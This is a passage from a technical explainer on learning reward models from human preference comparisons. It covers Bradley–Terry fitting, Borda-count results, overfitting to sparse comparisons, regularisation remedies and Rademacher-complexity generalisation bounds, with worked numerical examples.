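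Real training can break all three of the theorem's conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that every pair of distinct responses is equally likely. Halpern and colleagues allow any distribution, as long as both responses are drawn from it independently, and average the win rate over that distribution. The result need not hold when a response affects which other response it is compared with. Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0, and labellers mostly compare A with B and C with D. B wins about 27% of its comparisons and C about 73%, but the Bradley–Terry fit correctly puts B above C as long as some comparisons link the two pairs. The observed win rate is not a Borda count here, because B is mostly compared with A, which has a higher reward.

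The second condition is that each response can have any score. The third is that a minimum exists. If every labeller prefers A to B and nobody ever compares them with anything else, the loss keeps falling as the difference between their scores grows, so it has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared scores, with λ > 0, which guarantees one finite minimum. Majority-vote labels often create this problem because they turn a 60% preference into a unanimous one. According to Halpern and colleagues, training on these labels ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat in a majority vote, a different voting rule called Copeland's. In the example, it would put A first.

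A Borda ranking can also differ from the ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Suppose that including information about grants for low-income students makes an answer 1 unit worse for 80% of users and 10 units better for the other 20%. Including the information is better by 1.2 units on average, but the reward model scores that answer 1.39 lower because users prefer the other one by 4 to 1. With only two responses, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and the true risk equals the noise floor. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utility from labels that record only which answer a person preferred.

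Two experiments in the paper illustrate the effect. In a simulation, each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. A hidden coin toss either doubled the utility of alternatives of at least 0.8 or reduced it to zero, so their average utility continued to rise smoothly. Their Borda count, however, fell from 0.9 to 0.45 at that point, and the fitted reward model followed the Borda count closely. The other experiment used human comparisons of chatbot answers, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. This shows that pooling two criteria produces a compromise, but it does not test the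 Borda theorem, because the data did not contain every pair equally often and the models were neural networks with limited flexibility.

### What best-of-N data teaches a reward model

Many developers build comparisons by sampling N responses from a base policy and pairing the best with either the worst or a random other response from the same set. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask which reward function minimises true risk on such data. They assume that a perfect judge picks the response with the highest true reward and that there are no ties.

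They begin with a simpler scheme, in which the rejected response is a separate draw from the base policy. Their earlier paper had proved that the Bradley–Terry model holds automatically whenever the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. The best score is then the logarithm of how much more likely y is to appear as the chosen response than as the rejected one. In this case,

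r(x, y) = log [P_best(y | x)/P_base(y | x)] + c(x),

where P_best is the distribution of the best of N draws. Let F be the share of the base policy's responses that are no better than y. When individual responses are rare, the formula is approximately (N − 1) log F plus a constant. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the score is approximately (N − 1) log(F/(1 − F)).

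Both formulas increase with F, so they preserve the order of the true reward, as the paper proves in general. They do not preserve its size, because the score depends only on N and on where a response ranks among the base policy's outputs. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile scores 1.76 above the median response under the first scheme and 6.59 above it under the second, regardless of how much their true rewards differ. For β = 1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the better response by 5.8 under the first scheme and by 729 under the second. A developer who switches from random to worst rejected responses may therefore need to change β as well.

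In the schemes that developers use, both responses come from the same set of N, so the chosen one is always better than the rejected one. Every preference then has probability 1, and a class with unbounded scores contains no minimiser. The paper proves that for a convex class with bounded scores, the minimiser approaches that of the corresponding independent scheme as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two minimisers' score gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected response is random, and shrinks exponentially when it is the worst of the set. But the closed-form scores spread out roughly in proportion to N − 1, so for large N they no longer fit within a fixed bound, and the proof that they preserve the order does not automatically carry over to the bounded class. The analysis also leaves out the mistakes that real judges make.

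### Whether a correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that ranking responses correctly is enough for some uses. They call a reward model order-consistent if it always gives the higher score to the response with the higher true reward. Any strictly increasing transformation of r* is order-consistent. They conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is a reasonable but not a necessary choice, and that an ordinary classifier can replace it.

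The Borda theorem helps show when minimising true risk gives the right order. If y does better than y′ against every possible opponent, its average win rate is higher under any sampling policy. Its score is then higher too, provided that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently and scores are unrestricted. Sun and his co-authors assume that labellers pick the better response more often when the difference in true reward is larger. Under this assumption, a response with a higher true reward does better against every opponent, even if the probabilities follow a normal curve instead of the logistic one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden variation in utility has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, the reward model will nearly always rank responses by average utility.

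The condition fails when some pairs are easier to judge than others for reasons unrelated to the difference in reward. In the example with a 60% majority for A, A beats B but does worse than B against C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar reversal among labellers with limited attention. When three pairs come up equally often, the fitted model ranks B above A, although careful deliberation would favour A.

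Sun and colleagues also give a guarantee for a model that is not optimal but matches the labels well. If it agrees with at least a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, for small δ and ε, it orders at least 1 − 4ε − δ − κ of all pairs correctly, where κ is the probability that a pair is too close for labellers to judge reliably. Even with κ = 0 and the best choice of δ and ε, the guarantee exceeds 50% only if the model agrees with more than 98.4% of labels. At the 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors, no model could match more than about 84% of labels. The guarantee is therefore of little use for noisy human labels, though the argument about the optimum still applies.

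Ranking responses correctly is not enough when the policy has to trade them off against each other. Munos and colleagues give an example in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with true rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2 for responses 1, 2 and 3. The policy must write response 1 twice as often as response 2. Mixing those two earns an average reward of (log 9)/3 = 0.73, which is better than the log 2 = 0.69 from always writing response 3. If the score of response 2 is lowered from 2.20 to 2.00, the order stays the same, but the mixture earns only 0.67 and the optimal policy switches to response 3. A KL penalty works like a softer version of the two-to-one constraint.

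Maximising average reward and maximising the chance of winning a comparison are different goals, even with a perfect reward model. In the example, the mixture has a higher average true reward than response 3, but labellers would prefer response 3 to a draw from the mixture 50.5% of the time.

### Restricted reward classes

So far, we have assumed that each response could have any score. In practice, we can't set scores independently within the reward class, because changing a network's weights to raise one response's score also changes the scores of others. We write r° for the member of the class with the lowest true risk. Its approximation error is the amount by which L(r°) exceeds the lowest true risk of any reward function.

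Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 1. The Bradley–Terry model holds, and the three pairs come up equally often. The class contains only functions of the form w × length, where the lengths are 0, 1 and 2. True risk is lowest at w = 0.43, so r° scores the answers 0, 0.43 and 0.85. It ranks the long answer above the medium one, although 73% of labellers prefer the medium answer. Its true risk is 0.651 and the noise floor is 0.510, so the approximation error is 0.141.

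With a restricted class, the target also depends on how comparisons are sampled, even when r* exists and generates all the labels. If 80% of comparisons are between the medium and long answers, and the other two pairs make up 10% each, the best weight falls to −0.31. r° then gives shorter answers higher scores, so the short answer scores highest even though labellers like it least.

A restricted reward function can even contradict a unanimous preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) for rewards that are linear in a set of features. They construct two almost identical candidates, one of which every voter prefers. The pair differs too little to affect the weights, so the rest of the data determines them, and those weights favour the wrong candidate. The result holds for Bradley–Terry training and for a wider family of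 losses. Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, an unrestricted reward function could not make this mistake if all voters had consistent rankings, because the unanimously preferred candidate would have the higher Borda count.

Large neural networks are far more flexible than a weight on length, so their approximation error is probably much smaller, though nobody can observe L(r°) directly to confirm this. Sun and colleagues prove that the error of a neural reward model shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows, if the true preference probabilities are sufficiently smooth functions of a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and response. If that representation omits something labellers care about, a larger network on top of it cannot recover the missing information.

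The true risk of a trained reward model r̂ therefore has four parts:

L(r̂) = noise floor + misfit of the best possible scores + approximation error + [L(r̂) − L(r°)].

In the 90% cycle with equal weights, the second part is 0.368. In the length example, it is zero and the approximation error is 0.141. More comparisons from the same distribution reduce only the last part, the excess risk relative to the class. Adding the square of the length as a second feature would remove the approximation error, because the class could then reproduce all three true rewards exactly. Training would then have to estimate two weights from the same n comparisons.

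## Empirical risk, and why fitting makes it too low

Training minimises the empirical risk L̂(r), which is the average loss on the n comparisons in the dataset, because minimising the true risk would require comparisons nobody has collected.

If a reward model is chosen before anyone sees the data, L̂(r) is an unbiased estimate of L(r), because each of the n losses has expectation L(r) and so their average does too. If the comparisons are also independent, the standard deviation of the average is the standard deviation of a single loss divided by √n. The reward model from the earlier example, which puts the better response one point ahead when 73.1% of labellers prefer it, has a loss of either 0.313 or 1.313 on each comparison, with a mean of 0.582 and a standard deviation of 0.443. On 1,000 comparisons, its empirical risk will usually be within 0.03 of its true risk.

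### The optimism of the minimum

This guarantee does not cover the fitted model r̂, because training selects it for its low loss on these particular comparisons. Whatever the dataset, L̂(r̂) ≤ L̂(r°), since r̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. The best model in the class, r°, does not depend on the data, so its empirical risk is unbiased. Averaging over possible datasets gives

E[L̂(r̂)] ≤ E[L̂(r°)] = L(r°) ≤ E[L(r̂)].

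The last step holds because no model in the class has a lower true risk than r°. So, on average, the training loss understates the best true risk that the class can achieve, and it understates the fitted model's own true risk by even more.

Suppose ten labellers judge one pair of responses, and each prefers the better response with probability 0.731. The fitted score difference is the log-odds of the observed votes.

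| Votes for the better response | Probability | Fitted score difference | Training loss | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.620 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.585 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0.596 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.696 |
| 10 | 0.04 | infinite | 0 | infinite |

Averaged over all possible votes, the training loss is 0.527, although no reward model can have a true risk below 0.582. The training loss is too low on average, but not in every dataset. With six or seven votes, the labels happen to be noisier than usual and the training loss is too high. Fitting also makes vote shares underestimate the noise floor, because that method fits a separate probability to every pair.

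### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

A training run may also stop before it reaches r̂. Write r̃ for the reward model it actually returns, and L* for the lowest true risk of any reward function. Then

L(r̃) − L* = [L(r°) − L*] + [L(r̂) − L(r°)] + [L(r̃) − L(r̂)].

The brackets contain the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class; the estimation error, which comes from having only n comparisons; and the optimisation error, which comes from not fully minimising the empirical risk. A larger class reduces the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error, because it gives training more ways to fit chance patterns in the dataset.

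The optimisation error can be negative, unlike the approximation and estimation errors. For the earlier reward model that scores answers by w × length, true risk is lowest at w = 0.43. Suppose a small dataset favours long answers, so that its empirical minimiser is w = 0.8, and training starts at zero and stops at w = 0.6. The approximation error is 0.141 and the estimation error is 0.028. The optimisation error is −0.022, so minimising the empirical risk more thoroughly would have made the reward model worse.

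### When the loss has no minimum

In the last row of the table of votes, all ten labellers agree and the fitted difference is infinite. The same can happen across a whole dataset if some reward model gives the chosen response the higher score in every comparison. Statisticians call such data separable. Doubling all of that model's scores doubles every score difference and lowers every loss. With repeated doubling, the empirical risk approaches zero but never reaches it, so a class that allows unlimited scaling contains no minimiser.

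Scores can diverge even when some labels conflict. If each item has its own free score, a finite solution exists exactly when the items cannot be split into two groups such that one group wins every comparison between them. Ford proved this condition in 1957, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* also gives it. When such a split exists, some fitted probabilities equal 1, while others may stay strictly between 0 and 1.

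Repeated comparisons make this unlikely. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) bounds the probability that Ford's condition fails. For 100 responses whose true rewards span three points, its theorem implies that three comparisons of every pair, or 14,850 in all, keep this probability below 20%. In preference datasets for language models, most prompts instead appear once, with a few responses. When a single InstructGPT contractor ranked several responses, the ranking was consistent by construction, so scores chosen freely for each response could have matched every pair in it.

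In a real reward model, the scores of different responses can't be set independently, because they all depend on the same network weights. Sharing weights limits overfitting only if there are too few of them to fit every label. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) considers a linear model with at least as many features as data points. If the feature vectors are linearly independent, some setting of the weights matches every label, even if the labels are random. For a linear head on a frozen language model, the feature vector is the difference between the hidden states of the two responses. It has perhaps a few thousand entries, so the head may well be unable to fit all the labels in tens of thousands of noisy comparisons. A network with millions of trainable weights has far more capacity to fit them.

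Wu and colleagues also prove that if gradient descent continues indefinitely on separable data, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges. When the features follow a normal distribution and the labels are noisy, as under the Bradley–Terry model, the true risk tends to infinity as the training loss tends to zero.

### A thousand comparisons and one

Zhu and colleagues' paper on iterative data smoothing shows how a single label can do this. Three responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once.

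About 731 of the 1,000 labels will favour A over B, so the fitted difference between their scores will be close to the correct value of 1. The single comparison between A and C favours A with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.27. Either way, its loss is lowest when the difference between their scores is infinite. If the label favours C, the fitted reward model scores C infinitely far above A, and a policy trained to maximise its scores writes only C.

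The true risk rises very little at first. Suppose training stops when C scores 10 points above A. The expected loss on the pair A and C is then 7.31 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.58, but this pair makes up only one in 1,001 comparisons, so the true risk is less than 0.007 nats above the noise floor. Yet with β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of C against A by 22,000 when it should divide them by 2.7. The score difference would have to reach about 1,370 to raise the true risk by a full nat.

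### Two theorems about more data

The paper states two theorems that appear to conflict. In the consistency theorem, the true rewards and the distribution of comparisons are fixed, and one response's score is set to zero because comparisons reveal only differences. For every ε > 0, the probability that any fitted score differs from its true value by more than ε tends to zero as n grows. This result holds only if the comparisons link all the responses, as Zhu and colleagues note in an appendix.

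The overfitting theorem says that for any n above 500 there is a problem with three responses in which, with probability at least 0.09,

L(r̂) − L(r*) ≥ C

for any C, however large. The proof uses the rewards 1, 0 and 0 again and compares A with C with probability 1/n. The dataset then contains exactly one such comparison with probability of at least 0.36, and that label favours C with probability above 0.26. Multiplying the two gives 0.09. In that event, a policy that simply picks the highest-scoring response earns 0 instead of 1.

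This figure counts only misleading labels, but a correct label also makes the true risk infinite, because 27% of labellers prefer C. The true risk is infinite whenever all the comparisons of A with C favour the same one, which happens in about 51% of datasets. In another 37%, A and C are never compared, so the data don't determine C's score. Only about 12% of datasets give a finite, unique answer.

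The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the probability of comparing A with C as n grows. If that probability stays at 1 in 1,000, the number of these comparisons grows with n, and the chance that the data fail to give C a finite score falls from 88% at n = 1,000 to 28% at 5,000 and 7% at 10,000. In the overfitting theorem, the probability shrinks as n grows, so the dataset contains about one such comparison on average at every n, and the chance stays at 88%.

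Preference data for language models are closer to the second case. A developer who doubles the dataset usually adds new prompts and responses, and few existing pairs get more labels. But the three-response example exaggerates the difficulty, because C has a score of its own. In a network, comparisons on other prompts also affect C's score, and whether they improve it depends on what the network has learned. The theorem shows that consistency alone guarantees nothing for a given dataset, but not how badly a real reward model will overfit.

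### Overfitting in practice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the number of epochs (passes through the data) mattered far more than the learning rate when training InstructGPT's reward model. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% gave similar results.

Zhu and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation. They first simulated the construction from their overfitting theorem, with 10 and 20 responses and only 60 comparisons. The true risk of the ordinary fit fell and then rose as training continued. They ran only one random seed, so the result illustrates the theorem but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

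Their second experiment used a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. They replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model, using a reward model with six billion parameters as r*. Reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters all began to overfit after one or two epochs. Since the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, inconsistent human preferences cannot explain the result. On a second dataset, of summaries, held-out accuracy dropped much less, but even small differences in loss and accuracy led to significant differences in the reward the trained policies earned.

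More recent papers still report the problem. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch" and attributes it to memorisation. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers another family of models, reports that a single epoch worked better than longer training for a reward model with 72 billion parameters. These are brief remarks, each about one training set-up, but they suggest that larger networks have not removed the problem.

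Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM with 57,900 pairs and Community Alignment with 137,000. They used a language model with one billion parameters and trained small matrices added to it, with 22.5 million weights in total. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, with a sharp drop at the start of each new epoch.

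Unbiasedness helps explain these drops. During the first epoch, the network has not yet trained on the labels in the next batch, so the loss on that batch is a nearly unbiased estimate of the current model's true risk. (It is not exactly unbiased here because the researchers had already trained the language model to imitate the chosen responses.) From the second epoch on, the network has already trained on the comparisons in every batch, so the training loss underestimates the true risk.

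To find out which comparisons the models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues trained on 25 different subsets of each dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They measured memorisation of a pair as the average probability that models trained on it gave to the human choice, minus the average for models trained without it. Memorisation was greatest for pairs in which users rated the chosen response far above the other. The researchers suggest that training lowers the loss by widening score differences on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. One would expect this when scores can grow without limit. For PRISM, the loss function included the users' ratings, which may have contributed, but the pattern also appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss did not include ratings.

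A loss of two or three percentage points is much milder than a collapse, possibly because the researchers trained only about 2% of the weights. Earlier work they cite finds that such training leads to less memorisation than training the whole network. Accuracy also reflects only part of the damage, because it doesn't measure the size of score differences.

### Keeping the scores finite

Developers can limit overfitting by capping the scores, penalising large weights, stopping early or softening the labels. To see how these remedies differ in the three-response example, suppose that both true differences are 1, that 731 of the 1,000 labels favour A over B, and that the lone label wrongly favours C.

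| Method | Score of A minus score of B | Score of A minus score of C |
|---|---|---|
| Full minimisation | 1.00 | −∞ |
| Absolute scores capped at 2 | 1.00 | −3.0 |
| Penalty on squared scores, λ = 0.001 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Penalty on squared scores, λ = 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Gradient descent, 100 steps | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Gradient descent, 10,000 steps | 1.00 | −2.5 |
| Labels of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0 | 0.78 | −2.2 |

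A cap guarantees that a minimiser exists, but the misleading label still pushes C as far above A as the cap allows, so the order remains wrong. Bong and Rinaldo object that choosing a suitable cap requires knowing the range of the true rewards in advance. If the cap is too low, it adds approximation error.

The penalty in the table is λ/2 times the sum of squared scores, which guarantees one finite minimum. It has little effect on A and B, because a thousand comparisons outweigh it, but a large effect on C, which has only one. At λ = 0.01 the penalty restores the correct order, but at λ = 0.001 C still comes out slightly ahead. For a neural network, developers usually penalise the weights instead. In the linear models that Wu and colleagues study, a penalty on the weights also guarantees one finite minimum.

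Early stopping works in much the same way. With a step size of 1, gradient descent fits the difference between A and B to within about 2% in ten steps, while C takes about 600 steps to overtake A. Stopping anywhere in between gives the right order. Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time approaches the lowest possible true risk as n grows, even with more parameters than data. They also find that stopping after t steps of size η gives weights similar to those from a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt). The ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. Their stopping rule depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so developers have to use held-out comparisons to choose when to stop.

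Stopping training very early introduces another distortion. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its number of wins minus its number of losses. C, which has one win, therefore scores far below A, which has 461 more wins than losses. But a response that wins 510 of 1,000 comparisons gets twice the score of one that wins all ten of its own.

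Softening the labels changes the score differences that training aims for. A score difference of 6.9 fits a label of 0.999 best, so the scores stay finite even if every label agrees. *Command A* used a label of 0.999 for its most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties, in a second stage of training on about 350,000 examples. Softening all labels equally makes the fitted differences too small, and more data does not correct this. With labels of 0.9 and 0.1, a preference that 73.1% of labellers share is fitted as if 68.5% shared it, so the fitted difference is 0.78 instead of 1.

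Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues propose, softens the labels gradually. Every label starts at 1 for the chosen response. After each epoch, the method replaces it with a weighted average of the old label and the reward model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − γ) × old label + γ × predicted probability.

In the neural experiments, γ was 0.7. Suppose that after one epoch the reward model scores one response a point above the other. If the labeller also chose that response, the new label for the labeller's choice is 0.81, which a score difference of 1.46 fits best. If the labeller chose the other response, the new label is 0.49, and the comparison has almost no further influence. This helps when the original label was a fluke, but it also weakens labels that could have corrected a mistake in the reward model.

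The method relies on scores and labels changing at different speeds. When a pair has many comparisons, its score difference reaches the right value before the labels have moved far, but when it has few, the labels drift towards 0.5 before the scores can diverge. In the paper's experiments, held-out loss kept falling under this method after the ordinary fit had begun to overfit. But the training procedure also restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each epoch, which is itself a form of early stopping.

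That precaution matters because the paper proves that, with unlimited data, the procedure can converge only to a point where all responses have the same score. A variant that can converge to the true rewards performed worse in preliminary experiments and still overfitted. Iterative data smoothing therefore works by delaying convergence, and developers still need held-out comparisons to decide when to stop.

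## The standard bound on the gap between empirical and true risk

Developers can use held-out comparisons to decide when to stop training, but a held-out loss is also an average over a finite sample and can differ from the true risk. Learning theory bounds that difference for a single reward model, then extends the bound to every model that training could have returned.

### One fixed reward model

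Suppose every score lies between −B and B. The score difference d then lies between −2B and 2B, and the loss log(1 + e^(−d)) lies between log(1 + e^(−2B)) and log(1 + e^(2B)). These limits are 2B apart, because 1 + e^(2B) = e^(2B)(1 + e^(−2B)). With B = 3, the loss runs from 0.002 to 6.002, and the reward model gives no choice a probability above 99.75%.

Take a reward model r that someone chose before seeing the comparisons, and let ℓᵢ be its loss on comparison i. For any a > 0 and t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

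P(L(r) − L̂(r) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−ant) · E[exp(a Σᵢ (L(r) − ℓᵢ))].

If the comparisons are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n separate expectations. Hoeffding showed that a variable with mean zero and range 2B contributes at most e^(a²B²/2) to this product. The whole right-hand side is then at most exp(−ant + na²B²/2), which is smallest at a = t/B², where it equals exp(−nt²/(2B²)). The same argument works in the other direction. If we set the sum of the two probabilities to δ and solve for t, we get Hoeffding's inequality for this loss:

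|L(r) − L̂(r)| ≤ B √(2 log(2/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For B = 3, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.08 nats. The inequality holds regardless of how labellers choose, and even if r is a poor model.

The bound also covers a fitted reward model if the n comparisons are a held-out set. Training never used them, so the model doesn't depend on them and can be treated as fixed in advance. The bound is the same for a network of any size.

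Most developers would instead report the average held-out loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the earlier reward model with a score difference of 1 and a 73.1% preference, the standard deviation of the loss is 0.443, so 10,000 comparisons give an interval of ±0.009. Hoeffding's interval is about nine times wider, mostly because it allows for the worst case, in which half the losses are near 0 and half are near 6, with a standard deviation of 3. To guarantee a precision of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 660,000 comparisons, while the standard-error formula gives about 7,500.

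The narrower interval is usually more realistic, but it is an approximation that depends on estimating the variability of the losses from the sample. Without a cap on scores, it can be badly wrong. If one comparison in 20,000 has a loss of 10,000 nats, such comparisons add 0.5 nats to the true risk, yet 61% of held-out sets of 10,000 comparisons contain none of them.

### Choosing among many models

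Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the empirical minimiser r̂ on its own training data. The loss of r̂ on one comparison depends on all the others, because r̂ was fitted to all of them, so the expectation no longer splits into a product.

For a finite class, the union bound solves this problem. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the class contains M models, allowing each a failure probability of δ/M keeps the total below δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class then satisfies

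|L(r) − L̂(r)| ≤ B √(2 log(2M/δ)/n).

This bound holds for every model at once, so it holds for whichever one training selects. With a million candidates, B = 3 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.18. A million-fold increase in the number of models only slightly more than doubles the bound, because M appears inside a logarithm.

The same correction applies when developers reuse a validation set. If they evaluate 20 checkpoints on 10,000 held-out comparisons and keep the best, the bound on the gap between that checkpoint's empirical and true risk is 0.11 instead of 0.08. Evaluating the chosen checkpoint on a fresh test set of the same size would restore the 0.08 bound.

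Very large classes make the bound large, and sometimes the gap itself is large too. Suppose 10,000 fixed pairs get one label each, and 73.1% of labellers prefer the better response in every pair. The class contains one reward model for every way of assigning score differences of +6 or −6 to the pairs, or 2^10,000 models in total. The model that matches all the labels has a training loss of 0.002. Its expected loss on fresh labels for the same pairs is 2.36, because a second labeller disagrees with the first 39% of the time. The union bound on the gap is 3.53, which is only about 50% larger than the actual gap.

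### From the gap to the excess risk

A bound on the gap also limits how much worse r̂ can be than r°, the best model in the class. Adding and subtracting the two empirical risks gives

L(r̂) − L(r°) = [L(r̂) − L̂(r̂)] + [L̂(r̂) − L̂(r°)] + [L̂(r°) − L(r°)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because r̂ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Each of the other brackets is at most the largest gap in the class, so the excess risk is at most twice that gap. For the million candidates, this bound is 0.36.

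The factor of two is slightly larger than necessary. Because r° does not depend on the data, the bound for a fixed model is enough for the last bracket. Adding 0.18 and 0.08 then gives an excess risk of at most 0.26, still with 95% probability.

If training stops early and returns a model whose empirical risk is 0.01 above the minimum, the middle bracket can be as large as 0.01, and the bound rises by 0.01. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares r̂ with the true reward function instead of with r°, which requires adding the approximation error.

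### Infinite classes

If the weights of a reward model can be any real numbers, the class is infinite and the union bound fails. But models with nearly identical weights have nearly identical losses, so their failures mostly coincide. The standard argument exploits this by studying the largest gap directly:

G = the largest value of L(r) − L̂(r) over all r in the class.

Replacing one comparison in the dataset changes any model's empirical risk by at most 2B/n, so it changes G by at most 2B/n. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent draws that has this property. It gives

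G ≤ E[G] + B √(2 log(1/δ)/n), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The deviation of G from its expectation is therefore no larger than for a single fixed model. The size of the class affects only E[G].

To bound E[G], imagine a second, "ghost" dataset of n comparisons from the same distribution, with empirical risk L̂′(r). The expectation of L̂′(r) is L(r), so G is the maximum of an average over ghost datasets. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, so

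E[G] ≤ E[max over r of (L̂′(r) − L̂(r))].

Swapping comparison i between the two datasets reverses the sign of ℓ′ᵢ − ℓᵢ but leaves the joint distribution unchanged. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign sᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, without changing the expectation. Splitting the result into its real and ghost halves gives

E[G] ≤ 2 · E[max over r of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ ℓᵢ(r)].

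The expectation on the right is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how closely some model in the class can match a list of coin tosses. A class with a single model has a complexity of zero, because its losses have no systematic relation to the tosses. If a class can produce any pattern of +6 and −6 on the data, its complexity is 6, no matter how large the dataset is.

The last step replaces losses with score differences. The slope of the loss with respect to d is always between −1 and 0, so the loss never changes faster than the score difference. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, applying such a function cannot increase the Rademacher complexity. Therefore E[G] ≤ 2Rₙ(F), where F is the class of score differences r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and Rₙ(F) is its Rademacher complexity. This bound does not depend on the labels, because exchanging the chosen and rejected responses only reverses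 the sign of a score difference, and Rₙ(F) already averages over random signs.

### The theorem and its constants

Ackermann and colleagues combine these steps in an appendix, on the way to a weighted version for a changing policy. If no loss exceeds C, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(r̂) − L(r°) ≤ 4Rₙ(F) + C √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

The constants are correct. The 4 is the product of a factor of two from symmetrisation and another from the excess-risk argument. The 2/δ appears because each direction of McDiarmid's inequality gets a failure probability of δ/2. Doubling the deviation C √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) gives the second term.

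Two of the constants could be smaller. The proof bounds the change in total loss from a single comparison by C = log(1 + e^(2B)), but the largest possible change is 2B. These values are almost equal for B = 3, but for B = 0.5 they are 1.31 and 1. A more useful change is to treat r° as a fixed model, which replaces 4Rₙ(F) with 2Rₙ(F) and leaves the second term unchanged.

For a linear head on a frozen language model, we can work out the complexity by hand. The score difference is w · v, where w is the vector of weights and v is the difference between the two hidden states. Let the length of w be at most W and the length of v at most V. The best weight vector for matching the random signs points in the same direction as Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ, so

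Rₙ(F) = (W/n) · E‖Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ‖ ≤ (W/n) · √(Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²) ≤ WV/√n.

The first inequality holds because the signs are independent and the cross terms average to zero. With score differences up to WV = 6, the complexity is at most 0.06 for 10,000 comparisons. The theorem's bound is then 4 × 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.40. With a million comparisons, the bound falls to 0.04.

| Comparisons | Gap for one fixed model | Largest gap among a million models | Excess risk, linear scores, factor 4 | Excess risk, linear scores, factor 2 |
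|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 1.27 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

All entries assume B = 3 and δ = 0.05. When 73.1% of labellers prefer the better response in every pair, the noise floor is 0.111 nats below the loss from giving all responses the same score. A bound of 0.40 therefore cannot show that training was worthwhile. The theorem's bound falls to 0.111 at about 132,000 comparisons, or 65,000 with the smaller constant, and many preference datasets have fewer.

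The number of features does not appear in the linear bound, so the bound is the same for ten features as for ten million if WV does not change.

### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that scores are bounded. Both terms of the linear bound grow in proportion to the cap B, so raising B from 3 to 10 increases the bound at 10,000 comparisons from 0.40 to 1.34. Without a cap, the theorem gives no finite bound, because scores can grow without limit. Standard reward models have unrestricted outputs, so someone has to impose the cap. The largest score in the training data can't serve as the cap, because the model may score other responses higher.

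The comparisons must also be independent. McDiarmid's inequality and the swap with the ghost dataset both rely on this, but rankings such as those in the InstructGPT data produce several comparisons that share responses and a labeller.

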